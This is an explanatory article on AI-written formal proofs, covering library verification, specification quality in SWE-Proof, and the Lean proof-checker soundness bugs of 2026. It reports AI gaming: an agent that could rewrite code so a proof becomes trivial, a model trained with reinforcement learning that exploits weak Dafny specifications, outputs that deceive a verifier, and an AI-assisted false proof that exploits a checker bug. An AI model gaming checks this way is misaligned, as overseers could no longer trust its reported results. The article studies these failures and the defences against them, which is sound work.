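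Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 started this work in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had a Lean proof of a security property for a complete x86 program that uses glibc. The program is still single-threaded and statically linked. The theorem assumes a specific processor and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and it allows the program to crash during start-up.

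### Proving, patching and starting again

OSS-Verify handles each harness in four steps:

1. A compiler turns the library and the harness into a single RISC-V program.
2. A tool combines that program with the two models and writes out the theorem. People write no part of it by hand.
3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and the proof checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and the agent continues with that one.

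The fourth step gives the agent a way to cheat, because it may edit the program that it is supposed to verify:

```
parse(data): return nothing
```

This parser never crashes, so the proof would be easy. To discourage such rewrites, the project penalises patches, logs and audits every one, and gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. If the agent proves that its patch changes the result only for inputs that used to crash the library, the patch cannot have removed anything that worked.

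The project applied this process to 239 entry points, an average of about two per library, and found hundreds of bugs. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. According to Lim and colleagues, some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try.

Suppose a parser reserves 128 bytes for each one-byte item and calculates the total in 32-bit arithmetic. With 33,554,432 items, a 32-megabyte input, the total is exactly 2^32, which wraps around to 0, and the parser writes into a zero-byte buffer. A fuzzer working with inputs of a few thousand bytes would never trigger this overflow. An agent that tries to prove the buffer is large enough has to show that the number of items times 128 stays below 2^32, and finds that it can reach 2^32.

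Where the agent patched a library, the final theorem is about the patched version. The proof does not protect people who use the original until the maintainers adopt the patch.

Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports that the proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The program does little more than run one test, yet its proof is three times as long as the original seL4 proof, which took about 20 person-years. The xv6 development has about 180 lines per instruction, but its theorem also covers eight processor cores and power cuts.

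Nobody needs to read these proofs, so their length matters mainly because longer proofs take more computing to write and check. Lim and colleagues list the number of tokens used for the proofs as one thing to reduce, and suggest reusing proofs for code that several libraries share. This could save a lot of computing, because every statically linked program contains its own copy of the standard routines it uses. Without reuse, an agent may have to prove the same facts about copying memory or comparing text for each program.

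In two further experiments, Claude proved more than the absence of crashes. It proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the public specification of the zlib format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust, and proved with Verus that the interpreter follows a formal description of CPython, the standard Python interpreter.

Verus cannot check whether that description matches the real CPython, so the researchers compared the two interpreters on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The remaining 850 or so were all known edge cases, according to OpenNET.

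### Bugs that models miss in review

A proof attempt can expose a bug because the author must justify every step, including those a reviewer would skim. Category Labs, which develops the software for the Monad blockchain, compared proof attempts with ordinary code review by language models.

Monad accepts transactions slightly faster than it executes them. It uses a balance three blocks old to check whether the sender can pay the fee. If the sender has spent the money since then, they can't pay, and as of June 2026 this would have halted the whole chain. Monad therefore reserves 10 units of its currency in each account for fees, with some exceptions. The theorem states that for every transaction the system accepts, the sender can pay the fee when the transaction runs.

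One early design let users change the size of their reserve, with a delay of K blocks before the change took effect. If a user raised the reserve in block n, then between blocks n + K and n + 2K the system could accept a transaction that would be unable to pay. Category Labs gave several models the design document with this bug in it:

| Date | Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Review the design | Missed the bug |
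| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempt a proof in Rocq | Found it |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Review the design | Missed it and reported bugs that did not exist |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Review the design, with an old proof of a different design | Found it |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Review the design | Found it |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Review the design | Found it |

These are a handful of trials with one bug, which Category Labs considers too small a sample for firm conclusions. The newer Claude model didn't need the proof, although earlier discussions of the bug may have been in its training data. However, Opus 4.8 missed three other bugs in review.

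One of the three was in the first version of the reserve design. The system checked only the sender's balance at the end of a transaction, although a transaction from Bob can also drain Alice's account. The engineers had found this in July 2025, within weeks of starting a proof by hand. Opus 4.8 missed it in the same document but found another, perhaps subtler, flaw there.

Another bug was in the C++ code and had crashed a computer on Monad's test network. The engineers had already proved the design correct, but the code did not match it. Opus 4.8 failed to find the bug in repeated reviews. When the engineers gave it a formal specification of the function and asked it to sketch a proof, it produced an invalid argument that the code was correct. It found the bug when they asked for a counterexample in the same conversation.

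In that case the model never wrote a full proof. The useful steps were stating exactly what the function should do and asking the model to refute that statement. Category Labs now has its agents look for counterexamples before attempting a proof, because agents have spent days trying to prove false theorems.

A proof can still catch a bug that a search for counterexamples would probably miss. Monad's hashing code read two neighbouring 32-byte arrays through a pointer to the first one, which is the same kind of undefined behaviour as in the GCC example. Opus 4.8 missed this even when the engineers asked specifically about undefined behaviour. The engineers found the bug when they tried to prove that the C++ code did the same thing as its model.

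In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) worked on a larger scale, using Claude Opus 5.5 agents to translate CPython functions into Lean line by line. The agents tested each translation against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs and then proved theorems about it, and a second agent had to approve the result. By 9 November 2026, they had finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, in 613,318 lines of Lean.

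The work produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are minor, but about 55 let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Python's manual doesn't cover many of the odd cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary while the dictionary is searching for it, but a Lean definition must cover them because the proof checker rejects a function whose result is unspecified. The theorems are about the Lean copies, so they apply to the C code only as far as the copies match it.

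Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a similar case in *The proof is in the spec*. The head of Claude Code had Opus 5.5 formalise another piece of Anthropic's software and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but argue that a run like this doesn't establish whether the code is correct. A bug is easy to confirm, whoever or whatever found it, but concluding that no bugs remain requires knowing what the theorem states.

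### What a fuzz harness leaves out

For the 123 libraries, the theorem says as much as the harness does, and the harness was never meant to be a specification. Its job is to get random bytes into the library quickly, so it usually makes one fixed series of calls. Lim and colleagues, who come from a group with a decade of experience in fuzzing, show the consequence with an invented library that reads data in pieces:

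```
open(data, n):
    size = n; pos = 0

read(buffer, len):
    if pos >= size: return 0
    if len > size: len = size       # should be: size - pos
    copy len bytes, starting at data + pos, into buffer
    pos = pos + len
```

Suppose the data is 64 bytes long and a program calls `read` twice, requesting 40 bytes each time. The second call starts at byte 40. Since 40 is less than 64, `read` doesn't shorten the request, and it copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the data.

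The library's harness opens the data, reads once into a 64-byte buffer and closes it. On that single read `pos` is 0, so `size` and `size - pos` are equal and the mistake has no effect. An agent could prove that this harness never crashes on any input up to 64 megabytes. But any program that reads a file in two pieces, as it would if it followed the library's documentation, could trigger the bug.

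To see how much real harnesses leave out, Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs were public. For each library, they measured the share of the functions it offers to other programs that appear in the harness OSS-Verify used. The average was 22.1%, raised by three small libraries with 85% or more, and the median was 9.4%.

| Library | What it does | Functions in the fuzz harness | Functions in the proposed new harness |
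|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | Compression | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| bzip2 | Compression | 33.3% | 100% |
| simdjson | Reads JSON data | 13.1% | 90.3% |
| libpcap | Captures network traffic | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| cJSON | Reads and writes JSON data | 6.5% | 100% |
| Varnish | Web cache | 0.7% | 71.7% |

The percentages don't directly measure how much code is verified. One call to a parser can run most of the code in a library, but the measure counts it as one function. Developers also tend to aim their fuzz tests at functions that read untrusted data, where an attacker would start. But the measure can also overstate coverage, because it counts a function as covered even if the harness calls it only once, with fixed settings and right after start-up. A harness that scores 100% could still miss a bug like the one in `read`.

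### Harnesses that cover every legal use

The proposed remedy keeps the theorem and changes the harness. Lim and colleagues call the new kind a verification harness. It treats its input as a list of instructions about which functions to call:

```
test(input):
    while at least two bytes of input are left:
        kind, arg = the next two bytes
        if kind is OPEN:
            if something is open: close it
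            open the next arg bytes
        if kind is READ and something is open:
            read(buffer, arg mod 64)
        if kind is CLOSE and something is open:
            close it
```

Every allowed series of calls now corresponds to some input, as far as the input's length permits. "No input makes this program crash" therefore means that no program that follows the library's rules can crash the library. This is false for the faulty library because one input represents two 40-byte reads, and an agent would discover the bug when its proof failed.

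The conditions in the harness exclude calls that misuse the library, such as reading after closing. Conditions that are too strict would also exclude runs that should be checked, as with BMC-Agent's contracts.

To get the rules right, the researchers had one agent write the harness and another derive rules about the order of calls from the library's code and documentation. The second agent states them in linear temporal logic, a notation for claims about sequences of events. The rule for reading is:

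¬read **W** open ∧ **G**(close → **X**(¬read **W** open))

Here ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". "¬read **W** open" means that no read happens until an open does, and that no read ever happens if no open does. **G** means "at every point" and **X** means "from the next step on". So the rule forbids reading before the first open, and between a close and the next open. The agents wrote 234 such rules across the 29 libraries. They wrote 33 for libreac, the most for any library, and none for two libraries whose calls don't depend on one another. The new harnesses use 89.3% of the functions on average.

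These are better specifications, but they have no proofs yet. Lim and colleagues published the harnesses as a challenge to others and expect them to be much harder to prove. With a fuzz harness, an agent can follow one series of calls from a fresh start, but a verification harness requires an invariant that describes every state the library can be in after any number of legal calls, and a proof that each function preserves it. In the small example, `pos <= size` is the main part of the invariant. The corrected `read` preserves it, while the faulty one breaks it by leaving `pos` at 80 and `size` at 64. In a real library, the invariant has to describe linked structures in memory, and the proof has to work on compiled instructions.

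The new harnesses also have to be correct. A language model judged the rules, with spot checks, and the researchers then inspected the harnesses by hand and compared them with the documentation. The encryption libraries OpenSSL and Mbed TLS are among those where a complete guarantee would be most valuable, but the researchers left them out because each has more than 2,000 functions, and a harness covering them all would be too large to review properly.

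Such a harness is useful before anyone proves anything about it, because a fuzzer can run it too. The researchers found new bugs in the libraries this way.

Specifications that take less work to produce can also be worth using. Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that generating specifications mechanically from existing code makes it possible to oversee work on many code bases at once, since people have to check only the generator. The task in that project was to translate Rocq code into Lean, and the original code supplied a complete standard for the translation. A fuzz test supplies only part of the standard for a library, but this approach covered 123 libraries whose developers would probably never have written a specification, and it led to hundreds of repairs.

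Google DeepMind instead put its effort into a single library. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how people guided an agent that wrote specifications for the reference implementation of the Signal protocol for encrypted messaging. Other agents then proved that the library's unmodified machine code for 64-bit Arm processors meets those specifications. The properties include authentication and forward secrecy, which a harness that only looks for crashes could not express. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.

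The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. People still have to trust the specifications and the processor model, which total about 26,000 lines.

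## Whether the property proved is the property wanted: the SWE-Proof study

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, even if the specification is useless. Suppose an agent has to write and verify a sorting function, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. This program meets it:

```
sort(list): return []
```

An empty list has no two items out of order, so the proof is trivial. Adding clauses rules out this program but still leaves room for others:

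| What the specification requires | A wrong program that meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | Return an empty list |
| It also has as many items as the input | Return a list of zeros |
| It also contains only values from the input | Return the smallest item, repeated |
| The output is in order and is a permutation of the input | None, for whole numbers |

A permutation of the input contains the same values, each the same number of times. For whole numbers, the last specification allows exactly one output for each input. If the program sorts people by age, however, two people aged 30 may come out in either order. The specification also doesn't limit running time, so a program that tries every possible order until it finds a sorted one satisfies it, even though a list of 20 items has about 2.4 × 10^18 orders.

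### Specifications for 500 real coding tasks

Everyone knows what a sorting program should do, so an expert can spot a clause missing from its specification. Bug reports are vaguer about what the code should do. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, September 2026) added specifications and proofs to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. In the original benchmark, an agent solves a task if its patch passes hidden tests. The human fixes are mostly small, with a median of four lines added and two removed.

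One issue concerns the plotting library Matplotlib, which cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the plot's bounds from a simplified set of points. The specification of the repaired function has two main clauses:

- every point lies inside the box;
- each side of the box lines up with at least one point.

The first clause alone would allow an absurdly large box, and the second alone would allow one that still cuts points off.

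The repaired function calls another function that the fix leaves unchanged. Verifying that function, and everything it calls in turn, would take too much work. The specification therefore includes an axiom stating that the other function returns all the points in order. Agents wrote the specifications and axioms with access to the human fix and the hidden tests. They also rewrote the old and the repaired code in a language that one of three verifiers accepts: Nagini, which handles a form of Python, Velvet, which works inside Lean, or Lean itself. A task entered the benchmark only after it passed these checks:

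| Subject of the check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Repaired code | The verifier proves that it meets the specification |
| Old code | The verifier fails to prove it |
| Mutations | The verifier also rejects most versions of the repaired code with one operator changed |
| Shortcuts | The proof contains no unproved steps apart from the axioms |
| Axioms | No generated input makes the real function violate them |
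| Match with the real code | The rewritten code and the Python function agree on at least 100,000 inputs |
| Attacks on the specification | Language models find no correct program that it rejects and no wrong program that it accepts |
| Match with the human fix | A language model can justify every step of the rewriting |
| Leaks | The specification reveals no more about the fix than the issue does |

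All 500 tasks eventually passed, although Ma and colleagues relaxed the last requirement for a minority of them.

### How Claude Opus 4.8 scored

Ma and colleagues then gave the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 with different kinds of help. The ranges in this table cover the three verifiers:

| What the agent had | Patch passes the hidden tests | Patch passes the tests and a further check |
|---|---|---|
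| The issue | 85.0% | 58.2% (audit) |
| A verifier, with a specification it wrote itself | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% (proof) |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% | – |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% (proof) |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% | 80.0% (audit) |

In the audit, a language model looked for a test that the human fix passed and the agent's patch failed. It found one for nearly a third of the patches that had passed all the hidden tests. Some of these tests may check behaviour that the issue didn't specify, so failing one doesn't necessarily mean the patch has a bug.

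When the agent wrote and verified its own specification, its test score stayed about the same, and requiring a proof excluded almost no patches. A correct formal specification raised the score by about ten points. Part of that gain came from learning where to make the change, but the specification still added 6.9 points compared with an agent that knew the location.

Ma and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that only a formal specification closes the gap between passing tests and being correct. The evidence for this is weaker because the two kinds of patch were checked differently. The audit could compare any behaviour with that of the human fix, whereas a proof covers only what is in the specification. On the hidden tests alone, the English specification did slightly better than the formal ones.

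### What the rejected specifications left out

In a separate experiment, Opus 4.8 received only the issue and the code base. It had to write a specification and a program that provably met it. Three language models then tried to find faults, and a specification passed if a majority of them accepted it on all five counts below. On average, 56% passed, from 46.0% with Nagini to 61.4% with Lean. A specification could have several faults:

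| Fault | Share of specifications |
|---|---|
| Leaves out part of the behaviour the issue requires | 42.5% |
| Rejects correct code | 13.1% |
| Accepts wrong code in the functions it covers | 3.9% |
| Excludes inputs that the real code handles | 3.1% |
| Assumes something false about other functions | 1.9% |

Suppose an issue reports that a program swaps days and months, and the fix has to change both the function that reads dates and the one that prints them. A specification that covers only the reading function can be correct, and a program can provably meet it but still print the wrong date. Most of the rejected specifications had this kind of gap.

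Specifications that the agent wrote for itself failed the same audit in 92.3% of the tasks it didn't solve and in 50.5% of those it did. Inadequate specifications were more common when the patch failed, but a patch that passes its tests is still poor evidence that its specification is adequate. The auditors were language models, and Ma and colleagues call their verdicts evidence rather than proof. Stronger models have appeared since Opus 4.8 and may write better specifications.

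Sometimes the issue lacks information needed to write a correct specification. One issue for the machine-learning library scikit-learn proposed capping a set of thresholds at one. The developers instead set the first threshold to infinity, and the hidden test requires that value. An agent that formalised the issue exactly would have produced the wrong specification.

### A model that learned to exploit weak specifications

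Weak specifications do more damage when a developer trains a model on them, because training rewards any program that meets them. For the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write verified programs in Dafny. A program received a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it and 0.1 if it only compiled. The average reward on 265 tasks kept out of training rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

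Tan then read the model's answers to five of those tasks. One was a puzzle about packing cowbells, whose specification required only that the answer not be negative:

```
solve(n, k, L) returns result
    requires ValidInput(n, k, L)
    ensures result >= 0
{ result := 0 }
```

The model returned zero and earned the full reward. In another task, the specification defined a helper function that calculated the remaining area of a farm, and required the answer to equal the helper's result. The model called the helper. That program is correct if the helper is, so the leak matters more to someone training a model than to someone auditing code. But if the helper had a mistake, the program would repeat it and the proof would still succeed.

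Tan already gave no reward to answers that changed the specification or told Dafny to skip the proof. This stopped the model from weakening specifications, but the model could still exploit ones that were weak from the start. Tan therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 score a wider collection of 2,334 tasks for difficulty, leaks and agreement with the English description, and kept 1,149. In a new run on these tasks, the reward peaked at 0.247. Since the filter also removed the easiest tasks, the lower peak doesn't show how much of the earlier gain came from weak specifications. A later version let the model see Dafny's error messages and try up to four times, which raised the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%.

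Gaming also distorts tests of models not trained for the task. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on annotating C programs so that a verifier could prove a given statement about them. Some outputs deceived the verifier or ignored constraints in the code. Excluding these lowered the measured accuracy by about 20%.

### Four ways to test a specification

Nobody can prove that a specification matches an intention that exists only in someone's head or in ordinary language, but several kinds of test can reveal a mismatch.

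One way to test a specification is to change the program and see whether the verifier still accepts it. If a function that finds the largest item in a list uses `>`, a tester changes it to `<`. If the new version also meets the specification, the specification is missing a clause. A change that the verifier accepts can also be harmless. Replacing `>` with `>=` in the same function gives the same answer, because it only affects which of two equal items the function keeps. This method also tests only the functions that the specification covers. In the audit of Opus 4.8's specifications, wrong programs exposed a fault in 3.9% of the specifications, while ten times as many had left out required behaviour.

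Another test uses examples of wrong results that a specification must reject. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, use a function that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. A model might write this specification:

```
requires the list is not empty
ensures result >= every item
```

For the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the correct answer is 5. The specification rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100. It also accepts 99 for an empty list, because it places no requirement on that case. It rejects one of the four wrong results, so it scores 0.25. Requiring the result for a non-empty list to be one of its items raises the score to 0.75.

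Huang and colleagues used such scores as part of the reward in training. On a benchmark unlike its training data, their model scored 26% higher at rejecting wrong results than a model that only imitated examples. The method gets its correct results by running the program itself, so if the program has a bug, the method treats the wrong result as correct. The method is good for describing existing code precisely, but it can't show whether the code does what people want.

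Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested specifications for 164 short programming problems against outside examples. Each problem had about 756 correct results on average and ten wrong ones, which came from mutated programs. A language model had to prove in Rocq that a specification accepted the correct results, and the specification failed if the model could also prove that it accepted a wrong one. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote specifications that passed for 46 problems, or 28%. Most of the difficulty was probably in the proofs, because Gemini managed to prove that human-written specifications accepted all the correct results for only 50 of the 164 problems.

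A third method is to have somebody else write a second specification and try to prove the two equivalent. The CLEVER benchmark does this, although about half of its reference specifications were wrong. If the attempt fails, either specification could be wrong, or the two could be equivalent and the prover didn't find the proof. Even if it succeeds, both could contain the same mistake.

Human reading can reveal an omission that every automatic check has missed, but it is slow. Yang's team needed several person-weeks to write and review specifications for the 164 problems, all of them single functions. An example from mathematics suggests that AI reviewers are a poor replacement so far. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) recounts that Meta announced in spring 2026 that AI had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the accuracy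 checks. Meta reported that 56% of the selected statements in one of the books had been translated, but a reader from the Lean community could not find any translated statement without a fatal error.

### Proofs about a copy of the program

Even with an ideal specification, a proof about different code doesn't show that the code being run is correct. In SWE-Proof, the project runs a Python patch, but the proof is about a version rewritten for the verifier. The specification for the Matplotlib function uses exact fractions, but computers normally store such coordinates as floating-point numbers, which are rounded and include a special "not a number" value. The proof doesn't cover what the Python code does with that value.

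Ma and colleagues tested whether the two versions matched on about 130 million inputs in total. For Lean and Velvet, they first had an agent translate the rewritten code back into Python so it could run. They consider this translation the weakest part of the guarantee. When Opus 4.8 solved a task, language models judged whether its patch made the same change as the code it had verified. They agreed in 99.3% of the cases they judged.

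Companies accept this gap too. Amazon uses an authorisation language called Cedar to decide who may access what. According to Tan, Amazon has a verified description of Cedar in Lean and tests the Rust version it runs against that description. Proofs about machine code, like those for the 123 libraries, avoid the gap but involve far more detail.

### Behaviour that nobody mentioned

A specification that relates inputs to outputs places no limit on anything else the program does. Take a function that should return true exactly when a guess equals an eight-character password:

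```
check(guess):
    for i from 0 to 7:
        if guess[i] != password[i]: return false
    return true
```

This function meets its specification, but it takes slightly longer for each correct character at the start of the guess, so an attacker who can time it can work out the password one character at a time. A sorting function could sort every list correctly and also send each one to a stranger's server. A function that saves a file could report success while the data is still in memory, where a power cut would erase it.

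Ma and colleagues ran into this limit when they applied their method to 266 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with larger patches. For 22 tasks, they could not build a usable specification with any of the three verifiers. The old and new code computed the same values, so any specification of those values would have accepted both. Sixteen of the 22 patches only moved or renamed code. The other six changed how other code calls a function, how the program stores its data, or effects such as the handles a process receives.

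A specification can cover such effects if the model of the machine includes them. The model can record every message the program sends, and the specification can require that it send none. The xv6 theorem covers data after a power cut because its model includes the disk. For timing, a specification can require that two runs with the same guess and different passwords take the same steps, although the processor may still take different amounts of time to execute them. A general ban is safer than a list of known dangers. Requiring that the program send nothing over the network rules out every leak by that route, including ones nobody has thought of, but a leak by another route needs its own clause.

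### Logic bugs

In *No Room for Bugs*, Hellerstein (2026) separates universal properties, which every program should have, from arbitrary ones, which apply to a particular program. "Never writes outside an array" is universal, so one specification works for millions of programs. "Every voter can vote only once" is arbitrary, so somebody who knows what the program is for has to specify it. Code that violates a property like this usually keeps running with no sign of an error.

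Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) reported an attempt to find such faults with language models. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the details. The researchers took 21 known bugs from four widely used libraries, including the database SQLite, and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix. A bug counted as found if the model supplied an input that made the old and repaired versions behave differently. In half the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the code broke.

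| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with help from the model | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by the model | 0 | 13 |

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of actual values and uses a solver to find which inputs lead to each path. The model first found the 13 bugs in the last row by reading the code, and the symbolic engine confirmed only two, so these bugs mostly show the model's own skill.

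Knowing the rule made the largest difference, as having a correct specification did in SWE-Proof. But the researchers supplied exactly the rule that the code broke, which also strongly hinted at where to look. An auditor with new code would have to check many rules without knowing whether the code breaks any of them.

Models are getting better at working out the rules themselves. When reviewing code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. All the bugs were public, so some may have been in the models' training data. But the researchers also found new bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, the security project Caliptra and the Linux eBPF verifier.

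### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating ordinary language faithfully into a formal language is harder than the halting problem. Their argument starts from an imaginary textbook that lists infinitely many polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, all with whole-number coefficients. The textbook's author picks a number e and continues:

1. Let n be the smallest natural number for which pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ.
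2. Let r = 1/(n + 1).
3. Then, obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The last line is elementary algebra if r exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no smallest n without one, so r doesn't exist and no faithful translation is possible. A perfect translator would therefore have to know, for every e, whether there is an n without a solution.

For a single n, finding out whether the equation has a solution is already as hard as the halting problem. A program can try all combinations of x₁ to xₖ, but it will never stop if there is no solution. Even if the translator could get the answer for any given n, checking 0, 1, 2 and so on would never end if every n had a solution. Bastounis and colleagues show that, for k of at least nine, no other method works for every e either, even with a solution to the halting problem. Whether a program runs forever on some input is a question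 of the same kind. They add that other texts can make the translator's task even harder, without limit.

Checking the translation in Lean doesn't help. Lean's usual function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A careless translation would therefore set r to 1, and Lean would accept the proof. The same can happen with code. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so from "average = total / count" one can prove that the average of an empty list is 0, even if the real program crashes on it.

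The theorem is only a limited obstacle for software. A translator can write "if such an n exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1" without knowing whether n exists. Bastounis and colleagues could object that this changes the author's statement, which assumed that r exists. For a program, though, the conditional version is usually better, because it turns a hidden assumption into a precondition that the verifier must check wherever other code calls the function. The theorem also concerns a translator that must decide correctly in every case, and a human translator would face the same limit. As with termination, it is still possible to build a tool that sometimes answers "unknown".

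Bastounis and colleagues also compare OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean proof. The paper shows that solutions can become infinite in finite time. One step in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. The Lean proof still establishes the main theorem, but it does not confirm every step of the paper.

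A mathematician who wants to learn from the paper has reason to care about such differences, but someone auditing software can ignore them, because any valid proof will do as long as the final theorem and the definitions it uses are right. Much less text therefore needs to be translated faithfully. In SWE-Proof, the main problem with that text was that the model had left out required behaviour. Such omissions have little to do with undecidable definitions and may become rarer as models improve.

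## False proofs that a proof checker accepted: the Lean bug of July 2026

An auditor who is satisfied with a specification still depends on the program that checked the proof. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, the open problem in the CLEVER benchmark about halving and tripling numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean and a second checker called nanoda accepted it because both had bugs.

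### Why trust rests on a small checker

Readers of a Lean proof don't have to trust its author, because the proof checker, which many sources call the kernel, confirms every elementary step. They do have to trust the checker. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), it is deliberately small so that people can audit it.

The drawback of this design is that a bug in the checker can undermine every theorem. Suppose somebody gets it to accept 0 = 1. Then for any two numbers x and y,

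x = x + 0 · (y − x) = x + 1 · (y − x) = y.

If a program returns 7 and its specification requires 12, this argument proves that 7 = 12, and therefore that the program is correct. Lean has a statement called False, which should have no proof. Every other statement follows from False by a single rule. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) uses the term "soundness bug" for a bug that allows proofs of false statements, and notes that such a bug can always be used to prove False.

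### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Kumar knew that the proof was invalid. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a public bet between two formal-methods practitioners, explains that he used the proof to help launch his company, whose product relies on a different, verified checker. Both Claude and the people who reviewed the proof could tell that it was a cheat.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan, who had fuzzed lean-zip in April, reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The Lean team posted a fix an hour later (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

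The bug concerned data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree that holds a list of smaller trees. To handle these, the checker makes its own specialised copy of the inner type. Some types also have a parameter that none of their fields use:

```
Box(T, label):
    content: a value of type T
```

Nothing in a box depends on `label`, so `label` disappeared from the checker's copy, and the checker never examined the expression written there. An author could write an expression that breaks Lean's rules and use it to prove False. The fix makes the checker examine such expressions.

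Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger the bug. Lean's front end translates source code into elementary steps, and it catches the bad expression before it reaches the checker. Kumar's proof used a metaprogram, a program that runs while Lean builds a project, to send the definition straight to the checker. Some people suggested restricting metaprograms, but De Moura rejects this because an attacker could also write Lean's stored proof files directly, so the checker itself has to reject bad definitions.

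nanoda is an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It did examine the expression that Lean skipped, but older versions had a different bug. When an expression read a field from a record, they did not verify the name of the record's type. Kumar's proof used an expression that Lean never examined and old versions of nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the fix came a week before the report of the Lean bug, so an up-to-date nanoda was no longer open to that trick. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

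A second checker helps only to the extent that its programmers make different mistakes from the first's. Nanoda's bug was unrelated to the official checker's, so *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), an attack on automated proof, is wrong to blame blind spots that the two shared. That explanation does fit a third checker, lean4lean, whose code for data types was ported from the official checker's and had the same bug.

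### Other proofs of False in 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 had already found seven proofs of False in Rocq in March 2026, with tips from experts. Rocq checked the xv6 proof and the proofs for the 123 libraries.

In Lean, the Collatz bug was one of at least five routes to False that developers closed within a month. The release notes for Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describe them:

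| Release | Fault | Found by | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Some definitions could contain undefined variables | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | None if the checker runs in a separate process |
| 28 July | Unused parameters escaped examination | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | An old nanoda accepted the proof because of its own bug |
| 21 August | The result of an equality test depended on earlier tests | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | nanoda rejected both known exploits |
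| 21 August | A test answered "no" when it should have reported an error | Selsam, with internal models | nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| 21 August | A 32-bit counter in Lean's runtime could overflow | Selsam, with internal models | Checkers that don't use this runtime were unaffected |

The equality fault came from a test that was sound but incomplete, so it sometimes failed to recognise equal expressions. To save time, the checker stored the equalities it found and combined them. If it had found a equal to b and b equal to c, it treated a and c as equal, even where a direct test would have returned "no". A crafted input exploited this inconsistency to make the checker accept a definition with two mismatched parts.

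Triggering any of the three August faults required deliberately constructed input, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). Someone writing an honest proof would be very unlikely to encounter one.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports soundness defects in three other proof checkers, including drat-trim, which checks the output of SAT solvers. Philipp also found defects in five solvers, including Z3, which could report that a formula had no solution when it had one. A verifier that relies on such a solver would then approve a faulty program. Philipp had AI agents build two versions of checkers for the solvers' answers. One comes from an Isabelle theory with a soundness proof, and the other is a faster Rust program verified with Verus. The agents that write the code can't change the specifications after an independent review. The system certified all 3,726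 solver queries from 20 Rust packages.

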